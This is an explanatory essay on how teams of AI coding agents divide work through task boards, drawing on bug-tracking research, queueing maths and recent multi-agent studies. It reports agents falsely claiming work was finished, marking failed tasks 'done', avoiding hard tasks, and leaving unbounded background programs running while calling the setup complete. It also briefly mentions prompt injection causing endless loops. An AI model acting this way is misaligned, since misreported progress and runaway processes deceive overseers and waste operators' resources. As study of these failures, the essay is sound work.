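In *Not My Bug!*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) studied why bug reports get reassigned. They analyzed the whole bug database of Microsoft's Windows Vista, surveyed 358 employees, and read 50 reports that had been reassigned more than five times. The median report was reassigned twice, and 90% were reassigned five times or fewer. The most common reason was the search for a cause. For example, when a button crashes, the report goes to the button's owner, even if the fault lies several layers down. Other reports were reassigned because nobody knew who owned the component,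 the report was poor, teams disagreed about where to make the repair, or somebody was overloaded. Some people also avoided the work, and one respondent described colleagues who investigate "just enough to convince themselves it isn't their problem".

Employees called it "bug pong" when a report went back and forth between teams, but this was not a reliable sign of trouble. Reports that went from one person to a second and straight back at the start of their life were 16% more likely than the average report to be fixed. Typically, the second person had asked for missing details or pointed to the right owner. Reports that cycled between people at the end of their life were 3 to 12% less likely to be fixed, depending on the length of the cycle. Respondents explained that by then people were usually arguing about whether to fix the bug at all, so the doubt probably caused the cycle rather than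 the reverse. In a follow-up survey, respondents considered an average of 17.6% of reassignments harmful.

Jeong and colleagues built a model of who tends to pass bugs to whom and who finally fixes them, so that a report could skip the people in between. On past data, it removed up to 72% of reassignments. Guo and colleagues object that the people in between often contribute to the diagnosis, and that a shortcut may leave out someone essential. A count of reassignments does not distinguish a useful return, where the report comes back with new information, from a loop.

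The count would also miss the library's loop. A tossed bug keeps a single record that lists everyone it was assigned to, but tasks 45, 46 and 47 are separate records, each showing one owner and a normal completion.

### Why kanban teams limit work in progress

Tasks can go unfinished because people pass them around or because they start too many at once. Kanban, named after the Japanese word for a sign or card, addresses the second problem. In the system that Taiichi Ohno developed at Toyota after the Second World War, a workstation made more parts only when a card arrived from the station that used them. The fixed number of cards limited how many parts could pile up between two stations. Large piles tie up money and hide defects, because a worker may not reach the first faulty part until hundreds more have been made.

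Software teams took up the idea in the 2000s. A kanban board has a column for each stage of work and a limit on how many tasks each column can hold. If "in review" allows three tasks and already holds three, a programmer who finishes a fourth cannot move it there. It then makes sense for the programmer to help with the reviews, and everyone can see from the full column where the work is stuck.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives the arithmetic:

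$$W = \frac{L}{\lambda}$$

Here *L* is the average number of tasks in progress, *λ* is the average number finished per week and *W* is the average time a task takes from start to finish. If a team finishes five tasks a week with 20 in progress, each task takes four weeks on average. If it keeps only ten in progress and still finishes five a week, each takes two. The requester then gets an answer sooner and can correct a misunderstanding before more work depends on it. People who work on fewer tasks at once may also work faster. But if the limit on tasks in progress is too low, some people will have nothing to do while they wait, and *λ* will fall.

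Mao and colleagues' queue applies the same principle by allowing an agent one unfinished claim at a time. In both settings, the limit covers tasks that somebody has started but does not stop people or agents from filing new ones. The law also assumes that, over time, tasks leave the system as fast as they enter it.

### What carries over to agents

Some of these problems come from the work itself, so they should affect agents too. A symptom can appear far from its cause whether a person or an agent is investigating, and a date function that every page uses has no obvious owner on a team of either. Statuses become inaccurate because updating them is a separate step from doing the work. The three failed tasks that Hunt and colleagues found listed as "done" closely resemble Microsoft's forgotten records.

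But people could make up for a bad record in ways that agents mostly can't. They dropped by a colleague's office, which Aranda and Venolia list among the usual ways of coordinating. Guo and colleagues found that a report was less likely to be reassigned more than five times when its author and first assignee had the same manager or worked in the same building. An agent can post a question in the tracker, but only if it notices that something is missing. It may therefore make a wrong repair because of a gap that a person could have filled by asking a colleague.

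People on a team also know each other and the history of the project. A colleague who knew the tester with the suspected false alarm might have read her report as a request for a second opinion. An agent with only the text is more likely to take it literally and start fixing something. Agents that run on the same model share much general knowledge about programming, which should help them read each other's code. But that knowledge doesn't include the reason this library's newsletter uses an odd date format, and it could lead them all to the same misreading.

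Fatigue and embarrassment restrain people in useful ways. Writing a bug report takes time, and bad reports damage a person's reputation. Guo and colleagues measured reputation as the number of a person's earlier reports that were fixed, divided by the number of earlier reports plus one. Reports from people with higher scores were less likely to be reassigned repeatedly. An agent can file a task using a few hundred tokens, and one that starts each session without memory has no reputation to protect unless someone tracks its record. It also doesn't get frustrated when the same task returns for the fifth time. At 50 days per reassignment, ten reassignments take people well over a year, which is ample time to lose patience. Agents could make ten in an hour, so the short reassignment chains in Eclipse and Mozilla don't show how long chains among agents might become.

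People can also answer questions about their work. At Microsoft, even someone wrongly listed as a bug's owner could tell a caller whom to ask instead. With agents, the name "worker A" on task 42 may refer to a run that ended last night, and a new run under the same name would have only what the old one wrote down. Agents are easier to investigate in one respect. Aranda and Venolia suspected that records would be more complete where people communicate only in writing and keep everything, and agents come close to that. If the operator saves their logs, much of the information that took 26 interviews to gather at Microsoft may already be in them, although not on the task board.

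## How do agents divide work through a board, and where does this fail?

The designer of a board must decide who may create tasks, who chooses which agent does each one, and who may close them. In the library example, the planner and worker A both created tasks, the workers claimed tasks for themselves, and the librarian closed the original request. The designer could instead let only the planner create tasks, or have an ordinary program assign them. The software can enforce these rules, or the agents can receive them as instructions, which they may not follow.

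### Equal agents and one shared file

The simplest design gives every agent the same rights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried this while testing whether many agents could build a large program, such as a web browser, with little human help. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. This lock covered the whole board and should have lasted only a moment, unlike a claim, which covers one task for as long as the work takes.

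Some agents held the lock on the shared file too long or never released it, and some crashed while holding it. Others tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. More instructions did not help. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then tried the file without a lock. Any agent could read it at any time, but an agent's change failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. A crashed agent could no longer block the others. The larger problem was that no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress. On the library's board, five agents would tidy the event page while none took on the time zones. Unlike Cursor's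 agents, Howison's open-source volunteers often put off hard work until it became easier.

Lin's account describes a system that Cursor kept changing, and it contains no controlled comparison. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may well handle a lock correctly, but correct locking alone would not make any agent responsible for the hard tasks.

### Planners and workers

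Cursor's next design gave agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of carrying it out, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether another was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until the slowest worker finished, and the plan could not change during a round.

To make the system more flexible, Cursor merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to explore the code, plan, start workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, create only a few narrow tasks, and report that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concludes that the executor had too many roles at once.

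In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and creates tasks, but writes no code. When it judges part of the job large enough to separate, it starts a subplanner that is responsible for only that part. Subplanners can start their own subplanners. Workers pick up tasks and work on their own copies of the code, without communicating with each other. When a worker finishes, it writes a handoff that covers what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The planner that requested the task receives the handoff and may then create more tasks.

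If the library used this design, worker A could not file task 45 itself. It would mention the missing time zones in its handoff, and the planner would decide whether to create a task for them. Every worker would have one planner above it, much as every contractor in Smith's Contract Net had a manager. The root planner still has a lot of freedom over how much work to create, and small changes in the wording of its instructions affect how much it creates. Lin found that the instruction to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while a request for 20 to 100 tasks led to much more ambitious plans.

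The system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour at its peak. Cursor didn't intend the resulting browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code. The commit count measures activity, so two agents undoing each other's changes would also raise it.

Cursor achieved this speed partly by removing checks. It removed an integrator agent that reviewed and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. A rule that every commit must be free of errors also slowed the system severely and led workers to leave their own tasks to fix unrelated faults. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a separate clean-up pass before release. The planner tree makes it clearer which agent is responsible for what, but no agent has to approve a change before it reaches the shared code.

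### Why locks alone do not prevent duplicate work

Cursor's lock failed because the agents handled it badly. Even when a lock works perfectly, agents can waste most of their effort, as Sarkar shows in *Before the Pull Request* (2026). Sarkar built grite, a tracker that stores tasks in git, the system most programmers use to keep their code and its history. The locks in Sarkar's experiment are leases, each covering one task rather than the whole board. An agent takes a lease before starting a task and releases it on finishing. If the agent crashes, the lease expires and another agent can take the task.

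Sarkar ran 2 to 32 agents on a fixed pool of tasks under three conditions. Some agents picked tasks freely, some had to take a lease first, and some had leases together with a shared record of which tasks were finished. With 32 agents, the averages were:

| Condition | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
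| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone fail because they only prevent two agents from doing the same task at the same time. If worker A finishes task 42 and releases its lease, worker B can take the lease and do the task again, because it has no record that the work is finished. The table implies that agents completed roughly ten or eleven tasks per round without coordination and about as many with locks alone, but most of these completions repeated earlier work. Agents with the shared record completed fewer tasks in total and never did one twice.

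Sarkar concludes that agents need both the lock and the record. The experiment shows that locks alone are not enough, but it did not test the record alone. The case for keeping the locks therefore rests on the reasoning that, without them, two agents could both start a task before either had finished it.

Sarkar's agents were also scripted programs, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units with no code behind them. The script made agents skip any task marked as finished, so the 0% follows almost directly from the setup. A language model might not check the record. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, removing one sentence from the instructions stopped agents from rechecking a shared store. An agent can also ignore a lease, because grite cannot enforce it.

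The record also identifies tasks by number, so it would stop a second attempt at task 45, but the reworded duplicate, task 47, would count as new. The 0% therefore covers only repeat attempts at the same task number, which are the easiest duplicates to detect.

### Claims inside a shared document

Pugachev's CodeCRDT used real language models and let agents claim work without a lock. One agent writes the outline of a program and leaves a marker wherever code is missing. To claim a marker, an agent writes its name on it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads it again. If two agents wrote at nearly the same time, the software keeps one name by a fixed rule, and the agent that still finds its own name goes ahead. This works only if the other agent's entry arrives during the wait. Pugachev gives a typical delay of 50 milliseconds and says that 5% of entries take longer than 200 milliseconds, so two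 agents could occasionally both find their own names and start writing the same code. If an agent crashes, its claim lapses after two minutes.

The 600 trials covered six small programs. For each program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the parts one after another in 50 runs and in parallel in another 50.

| Program | One at a time | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
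| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Working in parallel was 13% slower overall. Pugachev points out that the parallel agents took less time per thousand characters in five of the six programs, and took longer because they wrote more. But 82% more code doesn't help someone who wants a timer unless it makes the timer better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also graded the programs, gave the parallel versions 25% more points for performance and 8% fewer for code quality, but no person checked those grades.

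The three programs that got faster had fairly independent parts, such as the fields of a form, while the parts of the other three relied on shared information. This difference plausibly explains the results, but Pugachev sorted the programs by hand after seeing the code, and describes the text editor as loosely connected in one place and highly connected in another. The text editor's 7% gain is also doubtful, because Pugachev discarded 37 of its 100 timings as outliers.

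The agents' claims on tasks did not prevent semantic conflicts, the contradictions between parts found in Pugachev's manual review, because two agents can each stay within their own task and still produce incompatible work. A final agent had to find these conflicts with a program that checks the code for errors.

Agents could instead agree on important actions beforehand. In *CoAct*, agents investigate independently and share short notes, but decide together before taking any action that changes something outside their own work. They did better than either a single agent or parallel agents that did not communicate, in areas such as web research and financial analysis. Adding agents beyond a small team did not always help.

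### A board that wakes waiting agents

When one task depends on another, somebody has to notice when the earlier one is finished. An agent that keeps checking rereads its growing history each time. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, an agent that checked every 15 minutes for a day used about 152,000 tokens, roughly 165 times as many as one that used the Agent Board.

On the Agent Board, an agent writes down what it is waiting for, sets a watch on the task and stops running. The next post to that task restarts the agent. An agent called the Board Keeper handles events from outside, such as the end of a long computation. It reads the waiting tasks, works out which the event concerns and posts the news there. If a task specifies a kind of agent instead of a particular one, the Board Keeper creates an agent of that kind.

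Agents describe in prose what they are waiting for, so the Board Keeper has to interpret their descriptions. Hunt and colleagues simulated this with a small language model and 300 boards of four to seven tasks. The model never woke the wrong agent, even when another task closely resembled the right one, but it missed 9 of the 250 events that should have woken an agent. Such a miss may leave an agent waiting forever.

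Hunt and colleagues list six properties that hold however badly the agents behave:

- An agent's own posts never wake it.
- One post wakes an agent at most once.
- An event that occurred before the agent began to wait still counts.
- The Board Keeper makes one decision at a time.
- It does not report the same event twice in one task.
- Every post leaves a lasting record of its author.

Some of these guarantees cover less than they seem to. The guarantee about earlier events covers only timing, so the Board Keeper can still misread a task and miss its event. Finished tasks leave the board after a day. An agent can't trigger itself by posting, but two agents can keep triggering each other, which is enough to cause the time-zone loop.

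The rest depends on agents following their instructions:

| Left to convention | What can happen on the library's board |
|---|---|
| Exclusive assignment | Workers A and B both take task 45 |
| Orderly statuses | Worker B marks task 45 "done" before the review |
| Preserving simultaneous updates | Two agents edit task 45 at once, and the later version erases the earlier one |
| Termination | Worker A crashes, and task 42 stays "in progress" forever |
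| Freedom from deadlock | Two agents each wait for a task that the other intends to post |

The software could easily enforce exclusive assignment by refusing a claim on any task that already has another agent's name on it. Linda offered a comparable guarantee in 1985. Hunt and colleagues name this as the first rule they would move into the software, but they prefer to leave most rules as instructions while developers are still learning how agents should work together. Deadlock has no such simple fix as long as agents describe what they are waiting for in prose.

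### Task lists in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature for teams of agents, off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent creates tasks and assigns them, or its teammates claim them. The software uses a lock to prevent two teammates from claiming the same task, and teammates can't claim a task until its dependencies are complete. Agents can still fail to mark a task as completed, which keeps the tasks that depend on it blocked.

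Anthropic describes creating tasks as the lead's job. By default, however, teammates run inside the lead's session, and those that do also receive the tool for creating tasks, even if the user's settings for that type of agent forbid it. Nothing enforces this division unless the user adds a check that runs whenever an agent creates or completes a task and can refuse the change.

In OpenAI's Symphony, an ordinary program, rather than the agents, assigns tasks. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how this program checks the issue tracker Linear, every 30 seconds by default, and assigns each open issue to an agent running Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Only the program tracks which issues are claimed, so the agents never handle locks. By default, it runs at most ten agents at a time and assigns the highest-priority issues first, oldest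 first within each priority level.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues also designed Symphony to stop an agent that shows no activity for five minutes and try again later. If an agent ends normally but its issue is still open for work, Symphony starts another agent about a second later. This keeps long tasks moving, but an issue that no one moves out of "In Progress" will keep receiving new sessions.

Agents can create issues in Symphony, both when they break a plan into smaller tasks and when they notice an improvement outside their current task. People evaluate these follow-up issues and schedule them later. OpenSymphony, a separate package, instructs agents to put such issues in the "Backlog" column. Under Symphony's default settings, work on an issue there would not start until someone moved it. But agents usually have permission to change statuses, so the backlog reliably holds issues back only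 if agents don't move them out.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. But they also report that engineers who assign whole issues can no longer correct an agent while it works, and that some results completely missed the point.

Atlassian, which sells the issue tracker Jira, recommends a similar division of labor. Its developers first kept the plan in local text files, but the agents attempted work out of order, and interrupted work was hard to resume. An agent in charge of the others could also lose track of the plan. Atlassian therefore has a fixed program look for tickets whose prerequisites are done, mark one "In Progress" so that nothing starts it twice, and pass it to an agent. Atlassian has an interest in recommending Jira, but the reasoning also applies to other trackers. Unlike Cursor's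 planners, which continually create tasks, this program only starts existing ones.

| Design | Who creates tasks | Who decides which agent does a task | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's shared file | Any agent | Each agent, by claiming | The agent that did it |
| Cursor's planner tree | Planners | Workers, by picking up tasks | The worker, with a handoff to the planner |
| CodeCRDT | The outlining agent | Each agent, by claiming | The agent that did it |
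| Agent Board | Any agent or person | Any agent; by convention, the planner | Any agent; by convention, the reviewer |
| Claude Code teams | The lead and most teammates | The lead, or teammates by claiming | The teammate, subject to any added check |
| Symphony | People and agents | A fixed program | Usually the agent, often after human review |
| Atlassian's Jira design | Whoever writes the plan | A fixed program | The agent that did it |

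Software can determine who does a task just by comparing names and statuses. Deciding whether a task should exist, or whether the work is good enough to close it, takes judgment, and most of these designs leave much of that judgment to the agents.

Gas Town, by the programmer Steve Yegge, gives agents even more of the management work. *Welcome to Gas Town* (Yegge, 2026) presents it as help for people who run many Claude Code sessions and lose track of which is doing what. It keeps tasks and their dependencies in Beads, a tracker that stores them in git. An agent called the Mayor assigns work to temporary workers, and another, the Deacon, looks after the system's health. Yegge recalls in *Gas Town* that the Deacon used to kill workers mid-job. Symphony uses a timer to decide when to stop an agent. The timer can also stop an agent too early, but it follows a rule that people can read in advance.

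By May 2026, Yegge had moved all his own work to Gas City, the successor to Gas Town, as he notes alongside *Welcome to Gas City* (2026). In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he writes that he used Gas Town only to build itself. It worked well until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which always tried to do "just two more things" to Gas Town before starting any real work. Yegge mentions other problems too, but by his account this habit finally made him switch.

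## When does a board create work faster than agents finish it?

Claude Opus 4.7 itself tried to do its "two more things" to Gas Town. If it had filed them as tasks, other agents could have claimed them and filed two more each, doubling the list every round. Agents can also work endlessly while the list stays the same length. The table lists five mechanisms behind task loops and the events each would produce on the library's board.

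| Mechanism | Events | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks create more | Worker A finishes the calendar file and files two tasks about the event page. The agents that do those file two more each. | Multiply |
| Two agents undo or answer each other's work | Worker B repairs the time zones, which breaks the newsletter. Another agent restores the old format, which breaks the calendar file. | Stay about level |
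| Review and rework never end | The reviewer objects to the button's label. Worker B changes it, and the reviewer objects to its color. | One stays open |
| Agents rediscover the same fault | A nightly run reports that last year's events show the wrong time. The next night's run reports it again in different words. | Grow until someone repairs the fault |
| Tasks manage other tasks | An agent files a task to check on old tasks. The agent that does it files a request for an update on each one. | Grow with the length of the list |

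### Finished tasks that create more

BabyAGI, a short program that the investor Yohei Nakajima released in spring 2023, used this mechanism in its simplest form. A user gave it an objective and a first task. On each pass, a language model did the task at the top of a list, wrote new tasks based on the result, and reordered the list. No step checked whether the objective was complete, so the program ran until someone stopped it. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at about the same time, let a single agent choose one action after another. By default the user approved each action, but a "continuous mode" removed the approvals, and the documentation warned that the agent might run forever in this mode. Users reported that both programs went in circles, but these reports were anecdotes about 2023 models, and nobody reliably counted how often it happened.

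Whether a list like BabyAGI's grows depends on its reproduction number, *m*, the average number of new tasks an agent creates by finishing one. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) starts from the standard theory, in which an outbreak can persist only if each infected person infects more than one other on average.

Suppose people file *L* tasks a day and *m* is below 1. One of their tasks leads to *m* further tasks, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. Counting itself, it accounts for

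$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

tasks, so the total flow is *L*/(1 − *m*) tasks a day. The backlog is stable only if this is below *C*, the number of tasks the agents can finish in a day.

If the flow is higher, all the agents are busy. They finish *C* tasks a day and thereby create *mC* new ones, while people add *L*. Each day the backlog changes by

$$L + mC - C = L - (1-m)C$$

The next table uses *L* = 4 and compares a capacity of 30 tasks a day with one of 60.

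| *m* | Total flow per day | Daily change in backlog, *C* = 30 | Daily change in backlog, *C* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | −2, until it is gone | −8, until it is gone |
| 0.9 | 40 | +1 | −2, until it is gone |
| 1.1 | No limit | +7 | +10 |

At *m* = 0.8, each request leads to five tasks, and agents that can finish 30 a day easily keep up with the 20 that arrive. At 0.9, each request leads to ten tasks, and the agents would have to finish 40 a day to keep up. If they finish only 30, they create 27 follow-up tasks and receive four new requests, so the backlog grows by one task a day. With a capacity of 30, the tipping point is *m* = 1 − 4/30, or about 0.87. If agents start filing slightly more follow-up tasks, perhaps after a change in their instructions, a stable board could therefore become a growing one.

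Doubling the capacity solves the problem when each finished task creates an average of 0.9 new ones, but makes it worse at 1.1. Above 1, finishing a task adds more work to the list than it removes, so the backlog grows by 10 tasks a day instead of 7. The extra agents would still shorten the wait. After 100 days, a new task would have 1,000 others ahead of it instead of 700, but they would take 17 days to finish instead of 23. The library would be paying for twice as many agents, though, and have more unfinished work.

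A runaway board can also look more productive than a stable one to a supervisor who counts completed tasks. At *m* = 0.8 the agents finish 20 tasks a day because they run out of work, while at *m* = 1.1 they finish 30.

Looking at individual requests may not reveal the problem either. Suppose each finished task creates an average of *m* = 1.1 new tasks, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. About 82% of requests would still finish on their own, while the other 18% would keep generating tasks indefinitely. At four requests a day, about five of each week's 28 requests would never finish.

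The average can also hide runaway growth in one part of a project. The standard theory assumes that the number of people someone infects doesn't depend on who infected them. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* drops this assumption, so people who infect many others can pass the infection to people who do the same. Tasks may behave similarly, since a fault in tangled code often leads to more work on the same code. Suppose three of the library's four daily requests concern tidy parts of the site, where *m* is 0.6, and one concerns the booking software, where *m* is 1.4. The average is 0.8, which looked safe in the table. But if booking tasks lead only to more booking tasks, their number grows without limit, and they eventually take up most of the agents' time.

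### Tasks that come from neither people nor finished work

A bug-hunting agent that runs on a schedule files tasks regardless of how many the workers finish. If such agents file *H* tasks a day, a busy board's backlog changes by *L* + *H* − (1 − *m*)*C* a day. At *m* = 0.8 and *C* = 30, the library can take on just under two of these tasks a day before its backlog grows. If the bug hunters file three, the backlog grows by one a day, even with the same requests and workers.

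In practice, *H* may fall as agents run out of faults that are easy to find. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a project with about 30 scheduled agents in which open tasks peaked at 323 and then settled at about 140.

The growth of the backlog also depends on whether bug hunting expands with the rest of the system. The specification of CleverAgents, a system designed to build software with little human help, limits the number of agents that look for problems, to prevent "scope explosion". It allows 3 agents to search for problems or gaps in testing when 4 are implementing tasks, and 12 when 16 are. Because the limit is a ratio, discovered tasks can increase as fast as the capacity to deal with them.

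If *H* is a fixed share *h* of capacity, the daily change becomes *L* − (1 − *m* − *h*)*C*. Bug hunting then has the same effect as raising *m* by *h*. At three reports a day and a capacity of 30, *h* is 0.1, so a board with *m* = 0.8 behaves as if *m* were 0.9. If *h* is larger than 1 − *m*, adding agents in the same proportions makes the backlog grow faster.

A longer backlog leads to more duplicate reports because faults wait longer for repair and agents can keep rediscovering them. An agent that searches the library's site every night, without checking the board or remembering its earlier searches, could report one fault ten times if the repair takes ten days. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Loop Engineering*. When a scheduler restarts an interrupted job, the new run may open a second pull request or deploy the same change again because it has no record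 of what the first run completed. The researchers encountered such problems while developing a commercial design product but do not say how often.

Tasks about managing tasks can also multiply as a backlog grows, because there is more to sort, chase and report on. CleverAgents has 18 supervising agents, and its specification requires each to file tracking issues in the same tracker that holds the work. By default, only 4 of the 20 workers beneath them implement tasks. The rest review, search for problems, plan, write documentation or watch over the others. Issue 7875 was about correcting the bug-hunting supervisor's abbreviation in the documents that describe the agents and their tracking issues. Some of this work may well be worth doing, but it exists only because of the system for managing tasks.

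Suppose that 1% of the library's open tasks lead to another task each day, because an agent rediscovers a fault or asks for an update. With *m* = 0.8 and *C* = 30, a busy board's backlog would otherwise shrink by 2 tasks a day, so it now changes by 0.01*B* − 2, where *B* is the number of open tasks. A backlog of 150 still shrinks, but one of 250 grows, and grows faster as it gets longer. A burst of requests that pushes the backlog past 200 could therefore start the growth without any change in the agents or their instructions.

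### What the calculation leaves out

These figures are based on tasks of equal size, but real follow-up tasks usually vary in size. If finishing a task creates 1.1 new ones that each take half as long, an hour of work creates only 0.55 hours of further work. The agents can keep up, at least until the tasks become so small that reading the board takes longer than doing them.

The calculation also assumes that *L*, *C* and *m* stay constant, that any agent can do any task, that every task is ready to start, and that nobody deletes or merges tasks. On a real board, 20 agents may be idle, waiting for the same repair. Requests also arrive unevenly, so a stable board can still have long waits, especially when the total flow is close to capacity.

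Measuring *m* also takes care, because someone has to know which task led to which. A count taken too early will be too low, because yesterday's finished tasks may still lead to new ones. In the time-zone loop, the agent that restores the newsletter's old format may record no link to task 45, and task 47 would then look like a new request.

### How two agents keep waking each other

On the Agent Board, an agent's own posts never wake it, and Hunt and colleagues conclude from this that no agent can spin by writing to the board. That is true of an agent on its own, but a reviewer and a worker can produce the following sequence:

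1. Worker B moves task 45 to "in review". This wakes the reviewer.
2. The reviewer writes an objection and moves the task back to "in progress". This wakes worker B.
3. Worker B changes the code and moves the task to "in review" again. This wakes the reviewer.

Every wakeup comes from another agent's post, so the rule never applies. The Agent Board also ends a watch after it has woken an agent once, but this doesn't help here because each agent is still waiting for the other's answer and so sets a new watch.

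Each post in this cycle leads to exactly one more, so the activity neither grows nor dies out, but it still takes capacity from other work. If the time-zone loop uses 12 of the library's 30 daily completions, the agents have 18 left for other tasks, which need 20 a day at *m* = 0.8, so the rest of the backlog grows by 0.4 tasks a day. If three agents watch the same topic and answer every post, each post prompts replies from the other two, and the number of posts can double every round.

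*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a series of deliberate attempts to start such loops with two agents, Ash and Flux, which could use files, email and the chat service Discord. In one attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking for modified files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When asked about monitoring ten files this way, it correctly warned of wasted resources, but it left the two programs running.

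In another attempt, the researcher asked the two agents to compare notes. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and started posting its source code so the two could compare. It realized the mistake after about six minutes. This suggests a weakness in any rule about an agent's "own" posts. If a new run of worker A has a new name, software that compares names will treat the previous run's posts as somebody else's.

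The longest loop began when the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, less than half of what an agent used in one day of repeated checking in Hunt and colleagues' simulation. The case shows that neither agent treated nine days of conversation as a reason to stop, but it doesn't show that agents fall into such exchanges by themselves, because these two were following the researcher's instructions.

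### Review and rework without an end

*Adversarial Review* (2026) sets a strict rule for when an agent's work is good enough. A reviewer lists flaws in the work, and a critic challenges the list until they agree. The main agent may proceed only if the reviewer found no flaws on the first pass and the critic agreed immediately. Otherwise, the main agent edits the work and a new review begins. The reasoning is that work isn't ready if the reviewer or critic had to reconsider it.

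If each version has a probability *p* of failing this test, the work needs 1/(1 − *p*) versions on average. That is two versions at *p* = 0.5 and ten at 0.9, and if the reviewer can always find something to criticize, the work never passes. The formula is the same as the one for the flow of tasks because each round creates another with probability *p*. But *p* depends on the reviewer as well as the work, so telling a reviewer to be more critical raises *p* even if the code stays the same.

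Outdated approvals can also prolong a review. In Pang and colleagues' workflow, an approval covers one version of the code, so any later change cancels it. This protects against merging code nobody has checked. However, if a review takes an hour and agents change the code every half hour, each approval will be out of date by the time it is given.

Agents now review each other's work on a large scale. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and the same or another had reviewed, which was 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests in the data. The number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 75,000 in the third. When the author and reviewer were different products, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes, so agents could complete many rounds before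 a person looked. People may also have reviewed some of these pull requests, and the figures don't show how many reviews failed to end.

### How often agents loop

The most systematic count covers loops visible in a program's code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. Their software flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects (0.7% of those searched).

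| What repeats | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retrying after a failure | 17 |
| Calling tools | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the process again | 7 |
| One agent running, delegating to or evaluating another | 5 |

One assistant published by Nvidia handled an empty answer by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the prompt and calling the model again. It set no limit on retries, so a model that kept returning nothing would have kept receiving longer and longer prompts.

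Hou and colleagues found these loops by analyzing code and did not observe them running, so the 0.7% is not the share of projects that actually ran out of control. The figure also excludes loops where agents make no progress but the code gives no sign of it, such as the time-zone loop and most of the others on a board. Hou and colleagues also point out that a limit has to apply to the cycle that repeats. A cap on the number of steps in one agent's run does not stop a second program from starting new runs, as Symphony does for an issue that stays "In Progress".

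MAST, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is a catalogue of failures observed in runs of multi-agent systems. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the original MAST study found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven multi-agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify the failures of agents that carry out investigations. It gives rates of 15.7% for repeating a step without progress and 12.4% for failing to recognize that a task is complete. Repetition was the most common failure with every model, but GPT-OSS-120B had 86 instances and Gemini 3 Flash had 36.

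These rates don't apply directly to task boards. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the MAST researchers studied systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs them. It argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, doesn't occur when each agent has its own context. On a board, agents that start without memory would be more likely to repeat work as separate tasks.

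Attacks can also cause loops. *Agents of Chaos* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which hostile instructions in the text an agent reads caused endless repetition in over 80% of attempts. Anyone who can file an issue on a public tracker could try this.

### Telling a loop from useful iteration

Repeated steps are a poor sign that an agent is stuck in a loop. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents repeated steps in both successful and failed investigations. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 71% and 59%, respectively. Some of the repetition was probably a normal part of exploring a problem.

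The length of an exchange is somewhat more informative. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people reviewed code written by other people, the conversation lasted 1.76 rounds on average. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code, and 30.6% shorter when an AI reviewer started them. A tenth round is therefore unusual enough to be worth checking, though a difficult change may need that many.

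Outside observers can also be misled. The experiments in *Agents of Chaos* followed an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other. Their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

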